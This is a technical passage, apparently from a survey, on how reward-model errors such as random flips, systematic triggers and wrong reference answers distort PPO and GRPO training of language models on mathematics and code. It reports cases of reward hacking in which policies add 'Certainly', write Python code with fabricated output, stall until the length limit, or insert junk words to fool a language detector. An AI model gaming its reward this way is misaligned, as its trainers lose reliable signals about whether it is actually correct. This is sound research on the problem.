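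A bad critic can badly distort the advantages even if every score is right. PPO implementations usually start the critic as a copy of the reward model, a practice that Lambert traces to InstructGPT and that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) follows. But reward model training uses only the score at the final token, so the outputs at earlier tokens mean little. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, found that these earlier outputs were almost always negative. In one short summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. A critic with those outputs would make any token near the start look about 5.5 better than expected, regardless of which token the policy chose.

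In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a rule-based checker as the reward. Early tokens received inflated advantages, which favoured short responses, and the model's reasoning became shorter. It scored 5.6% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Pretraining the critic on responses from a fixed policy raised the score to 29.4%. When training with a learned reward model fails, the critic may therefore be a cause, as well as errors in the reward model's scores.

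### How far back an error reaches

PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. The method starts from the surprise at each token, which is the reward received there plus the change in the critic's prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

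This version omits discounting, as is common in RLHF. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later surprises. The reward model's score appears only in the last surprise, so an error in the score has weight $\lambda^k$ for a token $k$ steps earlier.

With $\lambda = 1$, the weight is 1 everywhere, so an error of 0.7 changes every token's advantage by 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common choice, the weight halves about every 14 tokens. At a distance of 200 tokens, it is $0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035$, so almost none of the error reaches the token directly.

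Lowering $\lambda$ filters random errors much better than systematic ones. The part of an error that the critic could not have predicted from the text appears only in the last surprise, and with a lower $\lambda$ its effect fades quickly over earlier tokens. The predictable part is already in the critic's predictions. When the policy writes the neat heading, the critic's prediction jumps at that token, and the token gets this jump at full weight even if $\lambda$ is 0.

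A $\lambda$ below 1 shrinks the contribution of correct and wrong scores at the same rate, so the advantage estimates for the early steps of a long solution depend almost entirely on the critic. Schulman and colleagues show that the gradient estimate is unbiased at $\lambda = 1$ however bad the critic is, and that a lower $\lambda$ adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate. But the estimate is unbiased only with respect to the reward the algorithm receives, so at $\lambda = 1$ any errors in the reward model enter the gradient in full.

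### Normalization

Many implementations then normalize, or "whiten", the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps the size of updates steady. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes whitening as important and notes that TRL, a widely used training library, includes it in its version of PPO.

Normalization cancels some errors completely. A reward model that doubles every gap between scores produces the same normalized advantages as before.

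Normalization can also amplify tiny errors. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. Their standard deviation is about 0.007, so their normalized advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The tidy and terse solutions, whose scores ran from 0.1 to 0.9, would get +1.3, −0.6, +0.6 and −1.3. The largest advantages therefore come from the group whose responses the reward model can hardly tell apart.

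This matters most if all four responses are wrong, which is common on hard problems. If a checker marks them all 0, there are no differences to normalize, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A learned reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, so normalization turns a gap of 0.02, which is pure error, into a strong preference for one wrong response over another.

The example divides by the spread within one prompt's responses, as GRPO does. PPO implementations more often normalize over a whole batch of prompts. If the spread in the batch is 0.3, a difference of 0.01 becomes only about 0.03. Normalizing over a batch amplifies small errors only if scores are close together across the whole batch. Without normalization, closely spaced scores instead produce a very small gradient, a problem that Razin and colleagues analyse.

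### Clipping

PPO reuses each batch for several gradient steps, and clipping limits how far those steps can go. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the objective for each token as

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. The limit prevents destructively large updates. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO's average normalized score was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

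Clipping does not affect the first gradient step on a batch, because every ratio starts at 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same slope. In later steps, it limits how much large advantages can change the policy, so one badly wrong score can do only limited damage per iteration. But the limit applies equally to right and wrong scores, and it resets with each new batch. If the probability of a token in the tidy wrong solution starts at 0.30 and rises by 20% per iteration, it reaches about 0.75 after five iterations. *Rate or Fate?* shows that for GRPO with small steps, clipping leaves the average direction of learning unchanged to leading order.

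In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) tested clipping by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics for 50 steps while randomly flipping some of the rewards. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, accuracy was 51.3% without clipping, 57.0% with PPO's usual clipping and 50.3% with very tight clipping. When they raised the rates to 30% and 40%, accuracy fell by 9.5 points without clipping and by 8.4 points with the usual clipping.

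Clipping therefore improved results at both noise levels, but the extra noise lowered results almost as much with clipping as without it. The test had no run with clean rewards, so clipping may have helped by making training steadier in general rather than by protecting against reward errors.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty starts at zero, so it can't reduce the first wrong updates. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and eventually balances the incentive to increase the score.

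At the balance point, the optimal policy gives each of the four solutions a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. With no penalty, the policy would eventually always produce the tidy correct solution. With $\beta = 0.1$, it settles at 88% correct, whereas the true rewards would take it to nearly 100%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it settles at 60%, compared with 88% under the true rewards. The penalty makes a temporary loss of accuracy permanent because it stops the policy before the weak signal about correctness has had its full effect.

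El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for random errors. GRPO with a fixed KL penalty settles at a strictly lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, though still above the accuracy it started from.

The penalty is more useful when a wrong response has the highest score. Without the tidy correct solution, a policy that starts with the other three responses equally likely is initially correct a third of the time. Its accuracy eventually falls to zero with no penalty, to 2% with $\beta = 0.1$, and only to 26% with $\beta = 0.5$.

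The best penalty strength thus depends on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 helped when the reward model had 70 billion parameters but not when it was smaller, perhaps because the larger model's scores were safer to optimize further.

### Why long solutions suffer more

A solution's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. With $\lambda = 1$, an error in the score multiplies the whole sum. When the reward model scores the terse correct solution 0.3, the update makes each of its steps less likely, including the clever step that solves the problem.

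Accurate scores cause a milder version of this effect, because the sound steps in a wrong solution also get a negative advantage. Over many samples, positive advantages from correct solutions tend to offset this, since sound steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Scoring errors slow this correction, and systematic errors can prevent it.

How much slower it gets depends on length. Suppose the errors are independent of the responses, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$. For a solution of $T$ tokens, the noise they add to the gradient has variance

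$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\,e\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big\|^2 = \sigma_e^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big\|^2 \approx \sigma_e^2\,T\,v$$

where $v$ is the average contribution of one token. The cross terms between tokens vanish because each token's gradient averages zero given the text before it. The noise variance therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A 5,000-token solution picks up 25 times as much as a 200-token one from an error of the same size.

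The useful signal may not grow with the length of the solution. Whether a solution is correct often depends on a few decisions, such as the choice of method or the sign of a term. The remaining tokens add noise but hardly any signal. If the number of decisive tokens stays the same, the longer solution needs about 25 times as many samples for an equally clear update. Dividing each gradient by the length of the response doesn't help, because it shrinks signal and noise equally. Real solutions probably need somewhat fewer extra samples than this, since longer ones tend to contain more decisions that matter.

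A lower $\lambda$ limits how much the noise grows with solution length. The score's error then reaches a token $k$ steps before the end with weight $\lambda^k$, and the squared weights sum to at most $1/(1-\lambda^2)$. For $\lambda = 0.95$ this limit is about 10, so the unpredictable part of the error adds no more noise to a 5,000-token solution than it would to about 10 tokens at full weight. But the true reward fades at the same rate, so updates to early steps depend mainly on the critic's value estimates.

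Yuan and colleagues measured this trade-off on AIME problems. They trained the critic with $\lambda = 1$, so the final reward reached its predictions for early tokens in full, and varied $\lambda$ only for the policy.

| $\lambda$ for the policy | Weight of the final score 200 tokens earlier | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.000035 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 41.9 |
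| 1.0 | 1 | 29.4 |

The drop at $\lambda = 1$ suggests that variance is a serious problem in long reasoning even when a rule checks the answers. A noisy reward model would add more variance. *VAPO* (2025), a later PPO variant for long reasoning, adopts the pretrained critic and the separate $\lambda$.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026) addresses the same problem by splitting the reward into local components, so that a token's advantage depends on nearby rewards rather than on one final score. This reduces the variance for early tokens but requires the local rewards to be accurate.

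### The algebra of right-or-wrong rewards

When both the true reward and the observed reward are 0 or 1, two error rates are enough to work out the average effect, provided the errors depend on nothing except whether the response is correct. A correct response then earns one minus the false negative rate (FNR) on average, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate (FPR). A single formula covers both:

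$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed reward} \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + (1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR})\,r^* = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

The false positive rate appears as a constant, so the baseline removes it, leaving the true reward multiplied by Youden's $J$. Errors of this kind therefore cause a scale error with $\alpha = J$ and extra variance, but no rotation. If $J$ is negative, the average update points in exactly the wrong direction. Experiments are needed to show how well the sign of $J$ predicts real training.

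One of the reward models that El Mansouri and colleagues measured was an 8-billion-parameter outcome reward model for mathematics. After they converted its scores to 0 or 1, it had a false positive rate of 21.6% and a false negative rate of 32.4%. Correct solutions therefore earn 0.676 on average and wrong ones 0.216, a difference $J$ of 0.46.

If the policy solves a fifth of the problems, the average reward is 0.308. The average advantage is then 0.368 for a correct solution and −0.092 for a wrong one. With a perfect checker they would be 0.8 and −0.2, so the errors shrink both to 0.46 times their proper size. About 84% of the variance in these rewards comes from errors, and only 16% from differences in correctness.

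GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which changes the factor. El Mansouri and colleagues show that it becomes

$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad \tilde\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}, \qquad \mu = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,p$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are correct, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the observed ones. The table applies this formula to the error rates of three reward models from their experiments. RM-Mistral-7B scored programs, with a false positive rate of 53% and a false negative rate of 23.3%.

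| Reward model | $J$ | Factor at 2% correct | Factor at 20% correct | Factor at 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Reward errors weaken the signal most on hard problems. When only 2% of responses are correct, accurate rewards have a small standard deviation, and normalization divides by it, which gives the rare successes a large boost. False positives inflate the standard deviation and remove most of this boost. AceMath-7B-RM, whose errors are nearly all false negatives, keeps 47% of the signal on such problems, while the 8-billion-parameter outcome model keeps 15%, a much wider gap than one would expect from their values of $J$. At 20% and 50% correct, normalization raises AceMath-7B-RM's factor above its $J$, because the many false negatives reduce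 the spread of its rewards.

This algebra holds only if the errors depend on nothing but correctness. Suppose the scores of the tidy and terse solutions are converted to 0 or 1 with a threshold of 0.5. Both tidy solutions pass and both terse ones fail, so the false positive and false negative rates are each 50% and $J$ is 0. Random errors at those rates would make the average update zero. Here the update is as large as with a perfect checker, but it reinforces tidiness instead of correctness.

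## Experiments that add random errors to the reward

According to the algebra of Youden's J, random errors should weaken the learning signal but not reverse it. To test this, experimenters take a checker they trust, flip some of its verdicts at random, train a policy on them, and compare it with a policy trained without flips. Any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the flips.

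### The threshold at J = 0

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues treat a policy's responses to a prompt as a handful of groups competing for probability. Each group is a recurring way of solving the problem or getting it wrong. GRPO makes the groups that score above average more probable and the rest less probable. The resulting equations are the ones biologists use for natural selection, with reward in place of fitness.

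In the simplest version there is one correct group and one wrong group. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong response, it changes during training as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above 0, wrong responses die out. At 0, nothing changes on average. Below 0, wrong responses take over. The size of $J$ affects only the speed, which is why the paper describes noise as a matter of "rate, not fate".

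The formula also implies that learning is slow on problems the policy nearly always gets wrong and stops if the policy never produces a correct solution. When there are several correct groups, the one that starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability, so the policy's solutions become less varied even with perfect rewards.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for 1,410 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The fourth column of the table shows each run's predicted initial learning speed relative to the run with clean rewards, calculated from their formula at that starting accuracy.

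| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predicted starting speed | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 0.52 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 0.52 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 0.23 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | −0.07 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The signs match the prediction. The claim about the eventual outcome of training remains untested, because every noisy run ended below the clean one and training was too short to show whether they would have caught up.

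At $J = 0.3$, false positives harm training more than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their results on the last phase of training, but those results predict the opposite, with faster convergence when there are no false negatives. The $\sigma(p)$ in the formula explains the finding better, because false positives inflate it when most responses are wrong. By the same formula, false negatives would become more harmful once the policy solved more than half of its attempts. The result is therefore good evidence that false positives are worse on hard problems, but not that they are worse in general.

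At $J = -0.1$, where the reward is slightly worse than chance, the formula predicts a slow decline in accuracy, at about 7% of the speed of clean learning. Instead, accuracy quickly fell almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that response length contributed to the collapse. As the policy got worse, it may have written more responses that exceeded the length limit, and the training software gave those a reward of 0 regardless of content.

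### Flipping whole questions under PPO

Most of these experiments use GRPO, but Lv, Xie and colleagues used PPO, as standard RLHF does, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, sampling four responses to each, with $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty. They set rewards with a rule that compared each final answer with a reference. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward of all four responses, so that wrong answers received 1 and correct ones 0.

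Without flipped rewards, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. Flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered the peak to 72.02%. Training collapsed at 50%, where the reward contains no information about correctness.

The 40% result is striking because the signal was so weak. $J$ was 0.2, and at the starting accuracy of 5%, differences in correctness accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the rewards. However, peak scores make unstable runs look better than they are because they exclude later performance.

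Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips, although it learned more slowly than the larger model. Llama-3.1-8B did worse even with clean rewards, and its accuracy fell to 0 when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions. $J$ is 0.4 in that case, so the threshold predicts slow learning rather than collapse. The formula describes only the average update, and if a policy seldom writes a good solution, variance in the updates may make it collapse before the average has had time to help. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between Llama and Qwen to Llama's weaker reasoning ability before reinforcement learning.

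The researchers also suspected that Qwen coped so well with reward errors because responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them by mistake does little harm. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead gave a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", and subtracted a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% but later fell because the policy learned to keep revisiting its own reasoning until it hit the length limit without giving an answer.

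The tolerance for flips looks less impressive next to the phrase reward, which contained no information about correctness yet came within 5.6 points of the clean run. Accurate rewards therefore added only about 5.6 points at the peak, and flipping 40% of the questions lost 3.8 of those. Much of the climb from 5% probably came from the policy learning to reason at length and to put its answer where the checker looked for it, which it would have learned from nearly any reward that favoured orderly solutions.

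### Whole groups and single responses

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips for single responses to be nearly harmless. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared both kinds of flip under GRPO and found the opposite.

They trained on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They added errors at a rate of 10% in four ways: an error affected either one test or all three, and either one response or every response to the prompt. The table gives the reward on 90 validation problems, scored without errors and multiplied by 100.

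| What each error flips | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 88.4 |
| All tests, every response | 89.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| One test, every response | 89.3 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests, one response | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| One test, one response | 85.4 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 86.4 |

Errors in individual responses' rewards lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors shared by the whole group lowered it by at most 1.4 points. Many of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern is the same for both models.

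All four kinds of error are equally common and have the same effect on a response's average reward. The difference comes from the way GRPO compares responses within a group. If an error flips every reward in the group, each $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. With a flip probability of $q$, the average advantage is

$$(1-q)\,A + q\,(-A) = (1-2q)\,A$$

At 10%, the policy keeps 80% of the clean signal on average.

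Groups in which all the responses deserve the same reward probably matter even more. Suppose that all eight responses to an easy problem are correct. Flipping the whole group's rewards gives every response 0. The rewards are still equal, so GRPO makes no update. Flipping one response's reward leaves seven rewards of 1 and one of 0. After normalization, the flipped response has an advantage of −2.6, so GRPO strongly penalizes a correct solution. With independent flips at 10%, at least one reward flips in 57% of such groups. These groups become common as the policy improves, so a growing share of the updates comes from flips of individual rewards.

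PPO lacks this protection because its baseline comes from the critic rather than from the other responses. If all four responses to a question are wrong and a flip gives each of them a reward of 1, PPO makes all four more likely. If the rewards were flipped independently, the errors would partly cancel out. Single flips may therefore be milder under PPO, as expected, though they are not under GRPO.

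Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. The average reward late in training was within 1 point of the clean run at rates up to 20% and 2.0 points below it at 30%. It dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss at that rate could be larger than the measured difference.

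Two features of the set-up made it easier for the model to improve despite the flips. The flips did not affect the 0.25 penalty for responses without a proper code block, so some useful signal remained even at a 50% flip rate. The untrained model also often ran out of tokens before finishing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish. A smaller test on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, likewise found almost no difference between clean rewards (60.0%) and 30% flips (60.3%).

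Whole-group errors can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. When Plesner and colleagues set the two rates separately, they used one random draw to determine whether to reject all the correct responses in a group and another to determine whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one of these errors happens, every response gets the same reward and the group contributes nothing to training. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so this design can't confirm or contradict the greater harm from false positives reported in *Rate or Fate?*.

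### Improvement from rewards without information

A reward decided by a coin toss has a $J$ of 0, and its expected policy gradient is zero because it favours no response over another. In 2025, however, Shao and colleagues reported that such rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly vanished on the more recent AIME 2025 problems.

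If a policy can improve so much under a reward that carries no information, improvement under a noisy reward doesn't prove that the policy learned from the reward. Experiments with noisy rewards therefore need a comparison run with purely random rewards. In the experiments with random flips, such runs mostly showed little or no improvement. The $J = 0$ run in *Rate or Fate?* gained only 0.6 points, and Qwen2.5-7B collapsed under PPO with 50% flips.

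Shao and colleagues attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before clipping stops the increase, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the policy already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style that resembles code, which often leads it to the right answer.

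In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derived a bound on this effect and concluded that it is too small to act as a learning signal. They found that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but that this alone doesn't improve its answers. They also observed gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and proposed that the gains depend on the model's strength, because stronger models write fewer wrong responses for random rewards to reinforce.

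Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The study that *Checking the Checkers* cites for these figures also tested an uncontaminated benchmark, where only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

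*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems, so contamination can't fully explain the effect. The paper also gives evidence that response quality alone can't explain it. The researchers took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add more selective and task-focused data. The researchers trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses.

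| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses, so the model being trained must also matter. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A slightly later checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but it never got above 23% without that instruction. They interpret this to mean that the model already has the ability and that almost any training in the right context can bring it out, if the model is far enough along.

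One run reached 80.0%, but the average gain in that setting was only 4.5 points. Wide variation between runs can produce a positive average by itself, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain 86.5. Large random changes to its parameters could therefore raise its average accuracy even if they had no preferred direction. A zero expected gradient means that an update has no direction on average, but accuracy can still change over hundreds of updates.

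Oertell, Zhan and colleagues argue that the algorithm is the reason training on random rewards can change accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient more faithfully, left its accuracy flat, as theory predicts. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, in either direction. With GRPO, the direction varied with the random seed.

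They then reduced the problem to a choice between two options with the same expected reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, didn't drift towards either. This fits the clipping explanation. GRPO's normalization can't be the cause, since Chen and colleagues prove that normalized advantages still average zero under random rewards.

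The toy problem shows that the bias exists, but not that it is large enough to explain 21.4 points in a language model. A steady pull towards the policy's existing habits should also push in the same direction each time, but GRPO gave opposite results with different seeds, which looks more like random drift. Several causes probably contribute. Drift and clipping change the policy, and its earlier training determines how often a change uncovers an ability it already had.

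### Noise that helps

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately added noise to correct rewards. Its method, reward dithering, adds a small random number with an average of zero to each reward before GRPO computes the advantages. The typical size of the noise was about 0.03, on rewards that were whole numbers such as 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 52.55% on MATH with dithering and 48.01% without it. On GSM8K, it reached 90.76% with dithering and 89.07% without it. Dithered runs also matched or passed ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in about a ninth of the steps.

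Dithering breaks the ties in groups whose rewards are all equal, so every group produces an update. Wei and colleagues think this encourages exploration and smooths the sudden jumps in gradient size that binary rewards cause.

Tie-breaking doesn't fully explain why the noise helps. GRPO normalizes advantages within each group, so noise of 0.006 should break ties as effectively as noise of 0.03, but it helped much less. Noise ten times larger than the best setting made training worse. A second argument, that dithering speeds up training by increasing reward variance, relies on a result from Razin and colleagues that gives only a minimum training time. Lowering that minimum doesn't guarantee faster training.

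When Wei and colleagues applied dithering to the continuous scores of a reward model trained on human preferences, it made no noticeable difference. Those scores almost never tie, so there were almost no ties for dithering to break. Its benefit when rewards often tie therefore gives no reason to think that a reward model's own errors help in the same way.

### How flips compare with a learned scorer's errors

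Random flips are about the mildest errors a reward can have, because the policy can't learn to trigger them. The flips in these experiments were also usually redrawn each time a problem came up, so the errors on any one problem averaged out over training, whereas a learned reward model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Persistent errors do more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on reference answers that were actually wrong, and it scored 8–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks than a model trained on clean data. Earlier work had reported almost no loss from labels that were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that many of those labels were correct. Human annotation errors in a database-query task lowered performance by 5–12%.

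Wrong reference answers also show that the $J$ threshold doesn't extend to errors tied to particular answers. When the reference answer is wrong, a correct response never earns the reward but a wrong response that matches the reference does, so $J$ is below 0. Random flips with a negative $J$ destroyed the policy in *Rate or Fate?*, but wrong reference answers did only moderate damage. One likely reason is that most wrong responses don't match the reference answer, so they still go unrewarded.

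Lv and colleagues tested real reward models on open-ended requests for help. They saved one reward model at three points in its training, when it ranked 85%, 75% and 65% of validation examples correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with each version. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85% model had a win rate only 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the policy trained with the 75% model, but 25 points above it against the policy trained with the 65% model.

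The drop between 75% and 65% accuracy can't be attributed to accuracy alone, because the weaker reward models also gave scores that were closer together, with a variance of 0.067 for the 65% model and 0.194 for the 85% model. Adding a small bonus for reasoning phrases when the score was low cut the 65% model's deficit from 25 points to 8. The bonus doesn't depend on whether a response is correct, so at least part of the deficit probably came from something other than misjudged correctness.

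Plesner and colleagues came closest to directly comparing random flips with a learned scorer on the same task. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1, against 90.0 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 after only 39 steps and then fell to 65.2, while the judge's scores kept rising. Even flipping 30% of the groups at random had lowered the score by only about 2 points.

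## Experiments that add systematic errors to the reward

The small judge model that replaced the unit tests may have done more damage than random flips because its mistakes followed patterns that the policy could learn. Testing this explanation requires errors with a known pattern and a way to measure the true reward throughout training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to the reward for decimal arithmetic problems. Each problem is a sum of three to six numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. A simple program can check the answers exactly, and they altered this checker to make a mistake whenever a response had a chosen feature, called the trigger. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, sampling four responses to each of 64 new questions per step. The altered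 checker set the rewards, and the original checker scored the same responses to track the true reward.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rewards a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
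| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| (Untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers containing the marker that opens a displayed formula, the policy first stopped using the marker and then learned almost as well as with a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false negative rate started near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But a policy can't get around a checker that rejects all answers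 to one kind of question, because it gets no signal on those questions.

Accepting near-misses produced a plateau, in which the true reward rises and then levels off below the result of clean training. With a tolerance of 10%, the checker accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 when the right answer is 79.637. The false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. From then on, almost every response earned a reward of 1, so the four responses to a question usually tied, and a tie gives GRPO no learning signal. Accuracy didn't fall, because nearly right answers come from mostly the same behavior as right ones.

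In the plateau runs, Qwen may have lost consistency more than ability. When the researchers sampled 16 responses per question, the policy trained with the "Certainly" trigger solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% for the cleanly trained policy. The untrained Qwen model also reached 53.3% on single attempts when they lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. The gap was larger for OLMo, whose "Certainly" policy solved 82.6% of the questions within 16 attempts, compared with 96.2% after clean training.

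The "python" trigger made both policies collapse, leaving them far worse than before training. The three outcomes were consistent across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" end differently

Both triggers give full reward for a single word, which a policy could add to an otherwise normal solution. With "Certainly" as the trigger, responses began "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and continued with mostly correct working.

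With "python", the policy learned to write Python code followed by a block of supposed output. Nothing ran the code, so the policy made up the output. For the problem whose answer is 79.637, it gave about −33.05.

The difference arises because a reward reinforces the whole response, including whatever usually accompanies the trigger. "Certainly" tends to precede an ordinary worked solution, while "python" tends to come with code. Once nearly every response contained code, nearly all of them earned a reward of 1, so the reward provided no signal to move the policy away from code.

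### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Egashira and colleagues measure what accompanies a trigger by its conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would have under the correct checker. A positive value means responses with the trigger are better than average.

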